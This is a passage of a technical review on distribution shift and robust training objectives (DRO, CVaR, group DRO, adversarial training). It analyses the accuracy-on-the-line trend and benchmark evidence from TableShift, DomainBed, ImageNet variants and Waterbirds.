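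Suppose a classifier with 95% ID accuracy has an alignment of 0.5 with Δ because of such information. The alignment term adds 0.25 to its OOD probit of 1.15, which raises its OOD accuracy from 87.5% to about 91.9%, so its effective robustness ρ is +4.4 points.

The practical gain is smaller, because turning a classifier towards Δ also turns it away from μ. If the rest of its weight vector points along μ, then the best classifier for the original task, which has no alignment with Δ, has 97.1% ID accuracy and 90.8% OOD accuracy. Relative to that classifier, τ is only +1.1 points.

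Partial information about the shift may not help. Suppose the designer knows the axis along which the class centre will move but not the direction, so the ambiguity set contains both αμ + βΔ and αμ − βΔ. If a classifier aligns with Δ in either direction, one of these shifts hurts it. Assuming that μ is perpendicular to Δ, the worst case is therefore mildest for a classifier with no alignment with Δ, and DRO puts the model back on the line.

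Pretraining data can supply the missing information about Δ. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution, whose class centre was shifted by the same βΔ plus a random displacement of its own. This raised OOD accuracy and lowered ID accuracy. For each amount of extra data, the models fell roughly on a separate line, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this once the training data depend on Δ. Outside data unrelated to Δ would not bring this benefit.

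Training data from several domains, such as several hospitals, can also contain clues about how a new domain will differ. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang prove a hardness result on how many training domains are needed to achieve a small error on a new domain. They use it to explain why specialized algorithms have done no better than ERM on multi-domain benchmarks.

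*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that standard learning theory offers no guarantee for new domains if they can differ from the observed ones in any way. Learning becomes possible with enough training domains if the inputs in each class are Gaussian and their covariance is the same in every domain up to a scaling factor. The paper's synthetic experiments suggest that the equal-covariance condition is stricter than necessary.

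### Shifts chosen against the classifier

The theorem also assumes that Δ is random. An adversary who knows the classifier can choose a Δ that points against it, which makes the alignment negative. Miller and colleagues simulated a Δ whose alignment with one chosen classifier was −0.03, about ten times the typical magnitude for a random direction in 100,000 dimensions. This broke the trend, and the chosen classifier's performance dropped the most.

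A shift can have the same effect without an adversary if it reverses a correlation that classifiers rely on. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many benchmarks show a line because they lack such shifts. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that memorized label noise can also make the slope negative.

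### Unequal covariance and ridge regression

The analysis so far assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction. If it is stronger in some directions than in others, models no longer fall on a line under a shift that just adds equal noise to every feature, and an ordinary penalty on large weights becomes an effective intervention.

An invented task with two features shows why. Feature A has class centres at ±1 and a noise variance of 1. Feature B has centres at only ±0.2, but its noise variance is 0.01, so it is the more reliable of the two. The shift adds noise with a variance of 0.5 to both features. The table compares the best classifier for the training distribution with the one that ridge regression finds at a penalty strength of 0.5. (Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights.)

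| Classifier | Weight on A | Weight on B | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1 | 20 | 98.7% | 63.6% |
| Ridge penalty | 1 | 0.59 | 86.8% | 80.6% |

(Only the ratio of the two weights affects the predictions.)

Without a penalty, the classifier puts a very large weight on B because B's signal is small but reliable. That weight also amplifies the new noise. The ridge penalty limits the weight on B, which lowers ID accuracy by 12 points and raises OOD accuracy by 17 points. In this example, the penalty changes the classifier's direction exactly as training on data with the extra noise would.

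Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 500 features. The models with good OOD accuracy had stronger ridge-type penalties, while penalties on the absolute size of the weights did not help. The theory also fits their CIFAR-10 result, where noise with the same covariance as the images gave a much straighter trend than isotropic noise.

Here a robust objective could beat the trend without outside data, because a designer can guess that the shift adds noise in every direction and build that guess into the training. A large enough Wasserstein ball contains noisy copies of the training examples, but the ambiguity sets of CVaR, chi-squared DRO and group DRO do not.

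### Changing the loss function

LeJeune, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Monotonic Risk Relationships under Distribution Shifts for Regularized Risk Minimization*, asked whether the training loss affects the relation between ID and OOD error. In their classification model, a fixed linear rule determines the true labels, and the shift changes how much the inputs vary in each direction. The simplest version of their result assumes that training inputs vary equally in all the directions they use. As the numbers of examples and dimensions grow together, every classifier trained by ERM with a ridge penalty then falls on the same curve, for any suitable convex loss, penalty strength, sample size and level of label noise.

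If the shift introduces no directions that were absent from the training data, the error rates e satisfy

ln tan(π·e_OOD) = ln tan(π·e_ID) + ½ ln h

The number h exceeds 1 when the shift emphasizes directions that matter little to the true rule, and models learn those directions poorly in training. At h = 5, an ID error of 5% becomes an OOD error of 10.8%. All the classifiers lie on the same curve because each is a multiple of the true rule plus random noise. The choice of loss changes only the proportions of rule and noise, so it only moves a classifier along the curve.

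This result covers average losses, but it plausibly extends to CVaR. Minimizing CVaR amounts to minimizing the average amount by which the loss exceeds some threshold, which is also an average of a convex loss. However, the threshold depends on the training data, so the theorem does not apply directly.

Models with different features can follow different curves. LeJeune and colleagues trained several deep networks to tell even from odd digits on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested them on ARDIS, a harder digit dataset. They fitted the theory's parameters separately for each network, and the resulting curves matched every network well except ResNet-50. Pretraining changes a network's features, so it could move a model to a different curve even if the objective stayed the same. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) examines reliance on misleading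 features more directly and finds that its measure of spurious correlation follows a similar trend to OOD loss in both linear and random-feature models.

### Models that make similar mistakes

Real images are not Gaussian, but *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) derives an approximate line without assuming a particular distribution. The derivation uses two conditions that researchers can check on labelled test sets.

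The condition on the models is that a more accurate model correctly classifies nearly every input that a less accurate one does. Mania and Sra measure violations by the dominance probability, the share of inputs that the weaker model gets right and the stronger one gets wrong. If models with accuracies of 60% and 80% made mistakes independently, this probability would be 12%. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of the pairs.

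The condition on the shift concerns three models at a time. Each input produces a pattern of right and wrong answers, such as "the first model is wrong and the other two are right". The probability of each pattern can change only moderately under the shift, but the condition doesn't cover the two patterns where all three models are right or all three are wrong. For the ImageNet models, a pattern with probability p on ImageNet had a probability between 0.69p − 0.005 and 1.38p + 0.008 on ImageNetV2.

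Together, the two conditions force the accuracies close to a line. When models are perfectly ordered, each model gains accuracy over the previous one from a set of inputs that only the better models get right. The shift can change the probability of each of these sets only by a limited factor, so the slope between one pair of models cannot differ much from the slope between the next pair.

Neither condition alone is enough to keep models near a line. Mania and Sra construct an example in which the shift violates the closeness condition, and perfectly ordered models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% have OOD accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90%. Models with the same ID accuracies that make mistakes independently can score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% OOD, even under a shift as mild as ImageNetV2. The middle model is then 16 points from the line through the other two. If the models were perfectly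 ordered, it could be at most 5.5 points away.

The real models fit a line better than this theory requires. With dominance probabilities of up to 5%, the theory guarantees that some line passes within 4.2 points of all three models at 60%, 70% and 80% accuracy. The real models deviated from the actual probit line by at most 1 point. On CIFAR-10.1, the closeness condition holds only if its limits are so loose that the guarantee is weak, yet the observed line is nearly perfect. The conditions are therefore sufficient for a line but apparently not necessary, and Mania and Sra do not explain why models make such similar mistakes.

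Under their analysis, a new model could rise above the line either by making different mistakes from earlier models or by getting right a kind of input that is much more common after the shift. They guessed that different mistakes explain the robustness of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images, but did not test this.

A DRO model could in principle lose less accuracy than an ERM model when a shift makes hard inputs more common. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) used a mixture of easy and hard images to illustrate how a linear relation can arise, without claiming it was the true explanation. Suppose 10% of the images are hard in the ID test set and 30% in the OOD test set. An ERM model that gets 98% of the easy images and 68% of the hard ones right scores 95% ID and 89% OOD. A DRO model that gets 96% of the easy images and 86% of the hard ones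 right also scores 95% ID, but 93% OOD.

This 4-point gain requires a considerable shift. If the DRO model gets right every image that the other model does, the images that only the DRO model gets right make up 1.8% of the ID test set and 5.4% of the OOD test set. Under the limits that Mania and Sra measured on ImageNetV2, the OOD share could be at most 3.3%. DRO is therefore less promising for a shift that resembles a rebuilt test set than for one that makes hard inputs much more common.

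### When DRO ends at the ERM solution

DRO and ERM can produce the same model when the model is overparameterized, meaning that it has more parameters than there are training examples. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that minimize a weighted average of the training losses, with weights that may change at every step. These methods include group DRO and most other forms of DRO. In a linear model with squared loss, every gradient step changes the parameters by a combination of the training inputs. If these inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels, so every weighting that brings the training error to zero reaches the same solution as ERM from the same starting point. For very wide networks, the predictions of the two methods become almost identical if the weights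 converge to positive values, the learning rate is small and training continues long enough. Linear classifiers with logistic loss also end up with the same decision boundary under similar conditions. A ridge-type penalty makes a difference only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. The proofs do not cover early stopping or networks of ordinary width. Because the solution depends on the training examples and the starting point, Zhai and colleagues suggest more data and pretraining as ways to improve on ERM. They also suggest loss functions for which the weights affect the solution.

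Strong regularization or early stopping can thus make a DRO model differ from an ERM model. But in the Gaussian model with a random Δ, a classifier learned only from the training data stays on the line even if it differs from the ERM model.

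## Benchmark tests of robust objectives on natural shifts

Direct tests of DRO on real data mostly agree with the Gaussian model. However, there are fewer of these tests than the usual summaries suggest, and assessing effective robustness from most of them takes some arithmetic.

### The evidence behind the usual claim

Papers on distribution shift often state that robust training methods do no better than ERM. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) cites the DomainBed and WILDS benchmarks for this. Taori and colleagues also cite DomainBed, and see a similarity to their own finding that robustness interventions rarely beat the trend. But their testbed had no DRO models, so their ImageNet results are not evidence about DRO.

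*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for domain generalization, where a model trains on several domains, such as photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object, and must then classify images from a domain it has never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. The nine included ERM and group DRO, which used the training domains as its groups. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and held-out domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. ERM did as well as or better than the other eight algorithms.

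A strong baseline accounts for part of this result. Earlier papers on these datasets mostly used ResNet-18, a small image network, while Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned the larger ResNet-50 and added data augmentation. Their ERM models averaged 85.7% on PACS and 67.5% on Office-Home, compared with 84.5% and 65.5% for the best published methods. A new algorithm on a larger network could easily have beaten the older ERM results even if the algorithm itself did nothing to improve accuracy.

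DomainBed includes group DRO but not CVaR or chi-squared DRO. Its summary scores are accuracies on the hidden domains, which give τ but not ρ. The results therefore support the conclusion that group DRO gained nothing over well-tuned ERM on these datasets, but they cannot show whether group DRO lies above the line.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argue that an algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters. The rule matters a lot for DRO because the radius of the ambiguity set is a hyperparameter, and a radius of zero gives ERM. Choosing the radius by ID validation accuracy will tend to favour a small radius, so the chosen model may barely differ from an ERM model. Choosing it by accuracy on the hidden domain uses information that a designer would not have. DomainBed includes both rules and a third that holds out one training domain at a time, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz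 consider the hidden-domain rule invalid for benchmarking.

An effect of DRO would be easier to detect on some WILDS datasets than on others. On FMoW-WILDS, Miller and colleagues found that models cluster tightly around a single line, even when pretrained on ImageNet, so a DRO model clearly above the line would stand out. On iWildCam-WILDS, models scatter more widely around the line, and for fine-tuned models the line also seems to depend on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A DRO model trained with a different weight decay from its ERM baseline could therefore appear robust because of the weight decay rather than DRO.

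### TableShift and the pooled trend

TableShift, the most detailed public comparison of DRO and ERM, uses tabular data instead of images. It has 15 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days or whether a household receives food stamps. In each task, the OOD data come from a part of the population that is missing from the training data, such as a different region, insurance type or group of schools.

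Gardner and colleagues compared 19 methods. Nine minimize the average loss: three kinds of boosted decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a plain neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and five more specialized networks. The robust objectives include DRO with chi-squared and CVaR ambiguity sets, two versions of group DRO (one with domains as groups, the other with the two answers as groups), and an adversarial method for changes in how common each answer is. The other six are domain generalization methods.

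Gardner and colleagues ran 100 rounds of hyperparameter search for each method on each task and kept the model with the best ID validation accuracy. They ran all the DRO variants on MLPs, so the MLP trained with ERM is the right baseline for τ. They report a single DRO result per task, without separating chi-squared DRO from CVaR.

Across all tasks and methods, ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of 0.81. This correlation pools tasks of very different difficulty, so it is not the kind of trend line that defines ρ. The MLP scores 98.8% ID and 92.5% OOD on predicting sepsis, but 59.9% ID and 54.4% OOD on predicting a long stay in intensive care. Pooling two such tasks would produce a positive correlation even if ID and OOD accuracy were uncorrelated within each task. Testing whether DRO beats the trend requires a separate line for each task.

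### Smaller shift gaps on TableShift

Gardner and colleagues conclude that robust methods can reduce shift gaps, but with lower ID accuracy. Their averages seem to show this clearly. The MLP has 84.5% ID and 77.4% OOD accuracy, a gap of 7.1 points, while group DRO over domains has 83.2% and 79.1%, a gap of 4.1 points.

But these averages cover different tasks. The figure for the MLP includes ASSISTments, a task about predicting pupils' answers in a tutoring system, where the MLP loses 35 points under the shift. Group DRO has no result there because the training data contain about 700 schools, too many groups to be practical. On the nine tasks where both methods have results, the difference disappears:

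| Method | ID | OOD | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, ERM | 83.5 | 79.5 | −4.0 |
| MLP, chi-squared or CVaR DRO | 83.3 | 79.4 | −3.9 |
| MLP, group DRO over domains | 83.2 | 79.1 | −4.1 |
| MLP, group DRO over answers | 81.8 | 78.0 | −3.8 |
| MLP, adversarial label method | 83.4 | 79.2 | −4.2 |
| CatBoost, ERM | 85.3 | 81.8 | −3.5 |

(Averages in percent, computed from the published results for each task.)

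The six domain generalization methods have gaps of 4.6 to 6.6 points on these tasks, all larger than the MLP's. CatBoost, which has no robustness feature, has the smallest gap in the table and the highest accuracy on both in-distribution and shifted data.

Group DRO over answers has 1.7 points lower ID accuracy and 1.6 points lower OOD accuracy than the MLP. Its gap between the two is 0.2 points smaller, but this is not a sign of effective robustness because both accuracies fall.

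### DRO and ERM with the same network

The next table compares DRO with ERM on every task. It also gives the score of a trivial rule that always predicts the more common answer in the training data.

| Task | Trivial rule (ID/OOD) | MLP, ERM (ID/OOD) | MLP, DRO (ID/OOD) | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | 77.6/36.4 | 80.8/61.2 | 80.9/64.7 | +3.5 |
| College completion | 87.3/68.9 | 94.7/84.5 | 95.0/86.2 | +1.7 |
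| Income | 67.9/60.2 | 82.8/81.3 | 82.8/81.8 | +0.5 |
| Food stamps | 80.9/78.0 | 84.1/81.5 | 84.4/81.9 | +0.4 |
| Unemployment | 96.6/94.8 | 97.3/96.0 | 97.3/96.1 | +0.1 |
| Diabetes | 87.3/82.6 | 87.7/83.2 | 87.6/83.2 | 0.0 |
| ASSISTments | 69.5/43.7 | 93.3/58.3 | 93.2/58.3 | 0.0 |
| Childhood lead | 97.1/92.0 | 97.1/92.0 | 97.1/92.0 | 0.0 |
| Sepsis | 98.8/92.5 | 98.8/92.5 | 98.8/92.5 | 0.0 |
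| Long ICU stay | 60.2/54.4 | 59.9/54.4 | 60.1/54.4 | 0.0 |
| Death in hospital | 91.5/87.6 | 91.2/87.7 | 91.5/87.6 | −0.1 |
| Voting | 80.4/75.4 | 89.2/86.0 | 88.1/85.3 | −0.7 |
| Hospital readmission | 58.4/50.6 | 64.8/61.2 | 62.8/57.8 | −3.4 |
| Home equity credit | 74.5/43.1 | 73.4/53.8 | 74.5/43.1 | −10.7 |
| Hypertension | 59.8/41.6 | 66.4/58.3 | 59.8/41.6 | −16.7 |

On four tasks (childhood lead, sepsis, long ICU stays and death in hospital), neither MLP does noticeably better than the trivial rule. Their shift gaps on these tasks mostly reflect the change in the share of positive cases between the ID and OOD data. In the sepsis task, for example, 1.2% of the ID cases and 7.5% of the OOD cases are positive, so a model that never predicts sepsis loses 6.3 points of accuracy. These tasks cannot show whether DRO is more robust to a shift than ERM.

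They also help to explain why Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between the shift gap and the change in how common the two answers are. For a model that always gives the same answer, the gap equals this change.

In the two large losses at the bottom of the table, the DRO model also just matches the trivial rule's score. On home equity credit, five of the nine average-loss methods do the same, so DRO is not the cause. On hypertension, however, all nine beat the trivial rule, and only the DRO model fails to.

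The CVaR objective may have caused this failure. With the standard logistic loss, a misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, because the model gave the correct answer a probability of at most one half. If a model misclassifies at least a fraction α of the examples, its average loss over the worst fraction α is therefore at least ln 2. A model that outputs 50% for every patient has a loss of exactly ln 2 on each one, so it is optimal under CVaR whenever every available model has an error rate of at least α.

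On the hypertension task, even the best method misclassifies 32% of the ID test cases. Unless the network could memorize its 216,000 training examples, CVaR for any α up to about 0.32 would be lowest for a model that gives every patient a probability of 50%. If that model leaned slightly towards the more common answer, it would get the score in the table. ERM doesn't have this problem because its average loss falls whenever the model classifies a patient correctly with more confidence.

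Random variation between training runs can explain most of the smaller differences. When Gardner and colleagues retrained some of their models with new random seeds, two more runs of the ordinary MLP on college completion reached 85.9% OOD accuracy, which reduces DRO's lead on that task from 1.7 points to 0.3. On food stamps, three runs of the ordinary MLP ranged from 81.1% to 81.7%, so gains of half a point there are not convincing either.

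The unemployment task is the clearest case of no effect, with DRO scoring 97.3% ID and 96.1% OOD and ERM scoring 97.3% and 96.0%. The trivial rule already scores 96.6% and 94.8%, so this task leaves little room for a better method to show an improvement.

### Effective robustness on five tabular tasks

The published accuracies also allow an estimate of ρ on five tasks. The others are unsuitable because the baseline models have nearly the same ID accuracy, the test set is very small, or DRO performs no better than the trivial rule. The baseline is a straight line through the nine average-loss models, and percentage axes are good enough because the accuracies in each task are close together.

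| Task | R² of the line | Typical scatter | ρ of DRO | ρ of group DRO over domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College completion | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.92 | 1.1 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| Food stamps | 0.90 | 0.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Public health insurance | 0.52 | 2.5 | −1.1 | – |
| Income | 0.38 | 0.7 | +0.7 | +0.3 |

(Scatter and ρ are in percentage points. Scatter is the standard deviation of the baseline models around the line.)

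No positive ρ in the table reaches twice the scatter of ordinary models. With nine models per line, these estimates are rough, and an effect of a point or less could easily go unnoticed. But a large benefit from DRO would have been visible on college completion or food stamps, where the models fall fairly close to the line.

Comparing ρ with τ explains two of the larger differences from the previous table. On public health insurance, DRO beats the MLP by 3.5 points OOD, but its 64.7% is in the middle of the 61.2% to 68.0% range for ordinary models with nearly the same ID accuracy. The MLP was one of the weaker ordinary models on that task. On hospital readmission, DRO loses 3.4 points OOD, yet its ρ is slightly positive because its ID accuracy also fell, which lowers the OOD accuracy that the trend line predicts.

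Income is the most favourable task for the robust objectives. Plain DRO and group DRO over answers reach 81.8% OOD accuracy and the adversarial label method reaches 81.9%, compared with 81.3% for the MLP. Group DRO over answers also has an ID accuracy of only 81.9%, which puts it about 1.6 points above the line. A method designed for changes in answer frequency could plausibly help, since high incomes make up 32% of the ID data and 40% of the OOD data. But one of the ordinary networks also reaches 81.8%, and the half-point lead over the MLP is about as large as the variation between seeds on the food stamps task. With several objectives and 15 tasks, a few results this good would also occur by chance.

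On the four tasks where the answer frequencies change most, group DRO over answers has OOD accuracy 0.9 to 24.8 points below the MLP's, although any advantage should be largest there. On public health insurance, where positive cases go from 22% of the ID data to 64% of the OOD data, it scores the same as the trivial rule. Selecting models by ID accuracy may be part of the reason. A model that is equally accurate on both answers will often lose ID accuracy when one answer is much more common, so this selection rule tends to discard the models that the objective was meant to produce.

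A stronger network does not rescue group DRO. Gardner and colleagues combined it with three of the specialized networks on five tasks. Two of the tasks have only one training domain, so group DRO over domains has nothing to reweight there. On the other three, the change in OOD accuracy compared with ERM was as follows:

| Task | FT-Transformer | NODE | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| College completion | −4.4 | −0.9 | −3.0 |
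| Food stamps | −2.1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Voting | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The gains are all on voting, where 2,772 OOD test cases give each accuracy a standard error of about 0.7 points. Two of the three losses on college completion are larger than that task's standard error of about one point. Gardner and colleagues suggest that group DRO may mainly help weak models such as the MLP, but on the nine shared tasks it did not help the MLP either.

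### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Adversarial training is the robust objective with the most evidence from large image models. For training images x₁ to x_N with labels y₁ to y_N, it solves

minimize over θ: (1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Here δ is a change to the pixels, and ε limits its size. Unlike CVaR or group DRO, this objective trains the model on images outside the training set.

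On ImageNetV2, adversarial training brings no clear gain. Taori and colleagues list ρ for nearly all of their models, and the ordinary ones range from about −0.9 to +1.0 points. A ResNet-50 trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255 of the brightness range has a ρ of +0.5, and one trained against changes of up to 8/255 has +1.35. The second value is slightly above the ordinary range, but that model's ID accuracy is only 47.9%, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

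An ordinary network that sometimes guesses at random is a fairer comparison. If the ordinary ResNet-50 guesses on about 37% of its inputs, its ID accuracy also falls to 47.9%, and its ρ on ImageNetV2, measured from the logit line, is about +3.6. If it guesses just often enough to match the ID accuracy of the model trained against the smaller changes, its ρ is about +2.5. Both adversarially trained networks are less accurate on ImageNetV2 than an ordinary network that guesses often enough to have the same ID accuracy.

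AdvProp trains on adversarial images alongside the original ones and avoids this loss of accuracy. The testbed includes EfficientNet networks of several sizes, trained with and without AdvProp. In sizes B3 to B7, AdvProp raised ρ by 0.1 to 0.6 points and ID accuracy by up to 0.8 points. In the smaller B1 and B2, it lowered ρ by 0.2 and 0.4 points. The gains in the larger networks may be real, since they are all in the same direction, but each is about the size of the sampling error on 10,000 images.

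The results are similar across the testbed as a whole. Among models with a robustness intervention or extra data, effective robustness against adversarial attacks has a correlation of −0.04 with effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNetV2. For image corruptions such as noise and blur, the correlation is 0.25.

### Robustness between video frames

Effective robustness against attacks correlates much more strongly with ρ on the two video tests that score a model on the worst of up to 21 similar frames, at 0.84 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.70 on YTBB-Robust. This is probably because the tests and the training objective both involve searching for a small change to an image that makes the model fail.

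A higher ρ still did not make these models more useful. The average τ of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s was strongly negative on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. On YTBB-Robust, their average ρ was +3.9 and their average τ was −0.7, so on average they nearly matched the ordinary network, and some of them beat it.

Data augmentation did better on YTBB-Robust when Taori and colleagues scored single frames instead of the worst one. These ResNet-50s trained on images with artificial defects:

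| Defect in the training images | ρ | τ |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | +5.4 | +6.3 |
| Noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression | +4.8 | +5.0 |
| Gaussian noise | +3.6 | +4.0 |
| Pixelation | +5.4 | +2.0 |
| Greyscale | +6.9 | +1.8 |

Both measures are positive for all five models, so the interventions are useful on this test. Video frames usually contain compression artefacts, which may be why training on compressed images helped most. But the benefit did not carry over to the other natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, the model trained on JPEG compression has a ρ of −0.2, and its ID accuracy is 2.5 points below that of the ordinary ResNet-50. Of the four baselines that Taori and colleagues fitted for shifts of this kind, the one for YTBB-Robust fits the data least closely, so the values of ρ are less certain than those of τ.

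The effect of augmentation can be narrow. Another model, trained on images with altered colour saturation, lost only 1 point of accuracy when test images had such alterations, while an ordinary model lost 12. On the video test, the first model still lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19.

### Paintings, sculptures and sketches

Adversarial training has its clearest success on ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. One adversarially trained model, which also has extra layers to denoise its internal features, reached a ρ of +22.7 points and a τ of +5.7. Because τ is positive, random guessing can't explain the high ρ. Taori and colleagues found substantial gains in both measures for several adversarially trained models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings.

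An AdvProp model had the highest accuracy on ImageNet-R of any model without extra training data, 57.8%, with a ρ of +7.5. Combining the augmentation methods DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort training images in many ways, gave a ρ of +10.2 for a ResNet-50 and +11.2 for a larger network. On ImageNetV2, the same two networks had ρ values of −0.1 and +0.3.

These results refute the general claim that, without outside data, no robust objective beats the trend on natural data. They don't contradict the narrower conjecture of Miller and colleagues, which concerns shifts like the one from ImageNet to ImageNetV2. They also don't show that reweighting methods such as CVaR or group DRO would help on ImageNet-R, because those methods only change how much each training photograph counts and can't produce images that look like paintings.

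Taori and colleagues leave open why adversarial training helps with renditions. One possibility is that a drawing keeps an object's shape but loses its fine texture, and adversarial training discourages a model from relying on fine details. The model with the highest ρ differs from an ordinary network in both architecture and objective, so some of its gain may come from the extra layers. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues suggest using AdvProp to train the same network that was trained with DeepAugment. Even on ImageNet-R, general resistance to attacks predicts ρ poorly, with a correlation of only 0.30.

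## Tests where the shift reweights known groups

Group DRO does much better when the shift only changes how common certain groups are and the training examples are labeled by group. Waterbirds is a common test of this kind. Sagawa and colleagues built this dataset of water birds and land birds to study models that rely on a photograph's background instead of the object in it.

### Birds and backgrounds

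To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or forest. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show land birds on land and only 56 show water birds on land.

A classifier could get 95% of such images right using only the background, but it would get every water bird on land wrong. Another might recognize 95% of the birds in every group, whatever the background. Both have the same average accuracy, so a model with 95% ID accuracy can have a worst-group accuracy anywhere from 0% to 95%.

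An ID–OOD plot for Waterbirds has average accuracy on the horizontal axis and worst-group accuracy on the vertical axis. In the test set, half the birds of each type appear on each background, which gives the rare groups enough images for a reliable estimate. Because this balance differs from the training set's, Sagawa and colleagues compute ID accuracy by weighting the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training set. Water birds on land get only about 1.2% of the weight.

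### Group DRO above the ERM models

The paired accuracies on Waterbirds, all for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, are as follows:

| Training | ERM: average | ERM: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong ridge-type penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
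| Best settings from a search | 97.0 | 63.7 | 93.5 | 91.4 |

The third row has the largest difference, but after one pass the ERM model is little better than the background-only classifier. The last row is a fairer comparison because the settings for both objectives were tuned on validation data with group labels. There, group DRO gains 27.7 points in worst-group accuracy and loses 3.5 points in average accuracy.

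Random guessing cannot explain this gain. If the tuned ERM model guesses randomly on 7.4% of its inputs, its average accuracy also falls to 93.5%, but its worst-group accuracy is then 62.7%, almost 29 points below group DRO. With the strong penalty, group DRO has nearly the same average accuracy as the tuned ERM model, and its worst-group accuracy is still 21 points higher.

A trend line would give an even larger ρ. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained 78 ERM models on Waterbirds and found that worst-group accuracy rises by about 8.3 points for each additional point of average accuracy. A line with that slope through the tuned ERM model predicts worst-group accuracy of about 35% at group DRO's average accuracy, which would make ρ about +57. But many of the models had worst-group accuracy near 20% whatever their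 average accuracy, so the line is a poor guide to the size of ρ, although ρ is almost certainly positive.

Sagawa and colleagues also found gains on two other tasks. The CelebA task is to classify whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 88.9%, while average accuracy fell from 94.9% to 92.9%. The MultiNLI task is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are misleadingly common in the contradictions. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.4%.

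These gains of roughly 10 to 40 points required strong regularization or early stopping. Without either, the networks fitted the training data almost perfectly, and both objectives had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA, as the theory of Zhai and colleagues would suggest. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO kept a 17-point lead even with standard settings.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the gain comes from using the group labels rather than from the worst-case objective. Sagawa and colleagues also trained models on the average loss while sampling every group equally often, and this alone raised worst-group accuracy to 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, equal sampling gave only 64.8%, slightly less than ERM, so the worst-case objective did matter there.

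### Whether these gains count as effective robustness

Where an improvement came from makes no difference to ρ, so by definition group DRO is effectively robust on Waterbirds.

The objection is that group DRO had advance information about the test. Sagawa and colleagues chose the groups because they knew the background would mislead the models. The worst group in the test is one of the distributions in the ambiguity set, and the training data included examples of it. In the Gaussian model, group labels would reveal information about the direction of the shift.

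*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) similarly distinguishes spurious correlations from more general shifts, such as new domains. A spurious correlation links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the task, like the background in Waterbirds. Correcting a model's reliance on that feature can improve worst-group accuracy without new data from the rare groups.

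*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, supports the objection. The researchers found consistent gains over ERM when the main problem was a spurious correlation or a rare class, but almost none when the test contained groups that were missing from training. On the three datasets with missing groups, group DRO, using classes as its groups, had worst-group accuracies of 76.4%, 31.1% and 31.1%, compared with 76.8%, 35.0% and 27.7% for ERM.

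CVaR, which needs no group labels, had no reliable advantage over ERM in the same benchmark. Its worst-group accuracy was 6 points higher on Waterbirds but 18 points lower on MultiNLI, and its average over the 12 datasets was 2 points lower.

Group DRO does not need exact group labels, though. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, which made 64 groups. Group DRO trained with these groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when trained with the exact groups and 37.8% for ERM.

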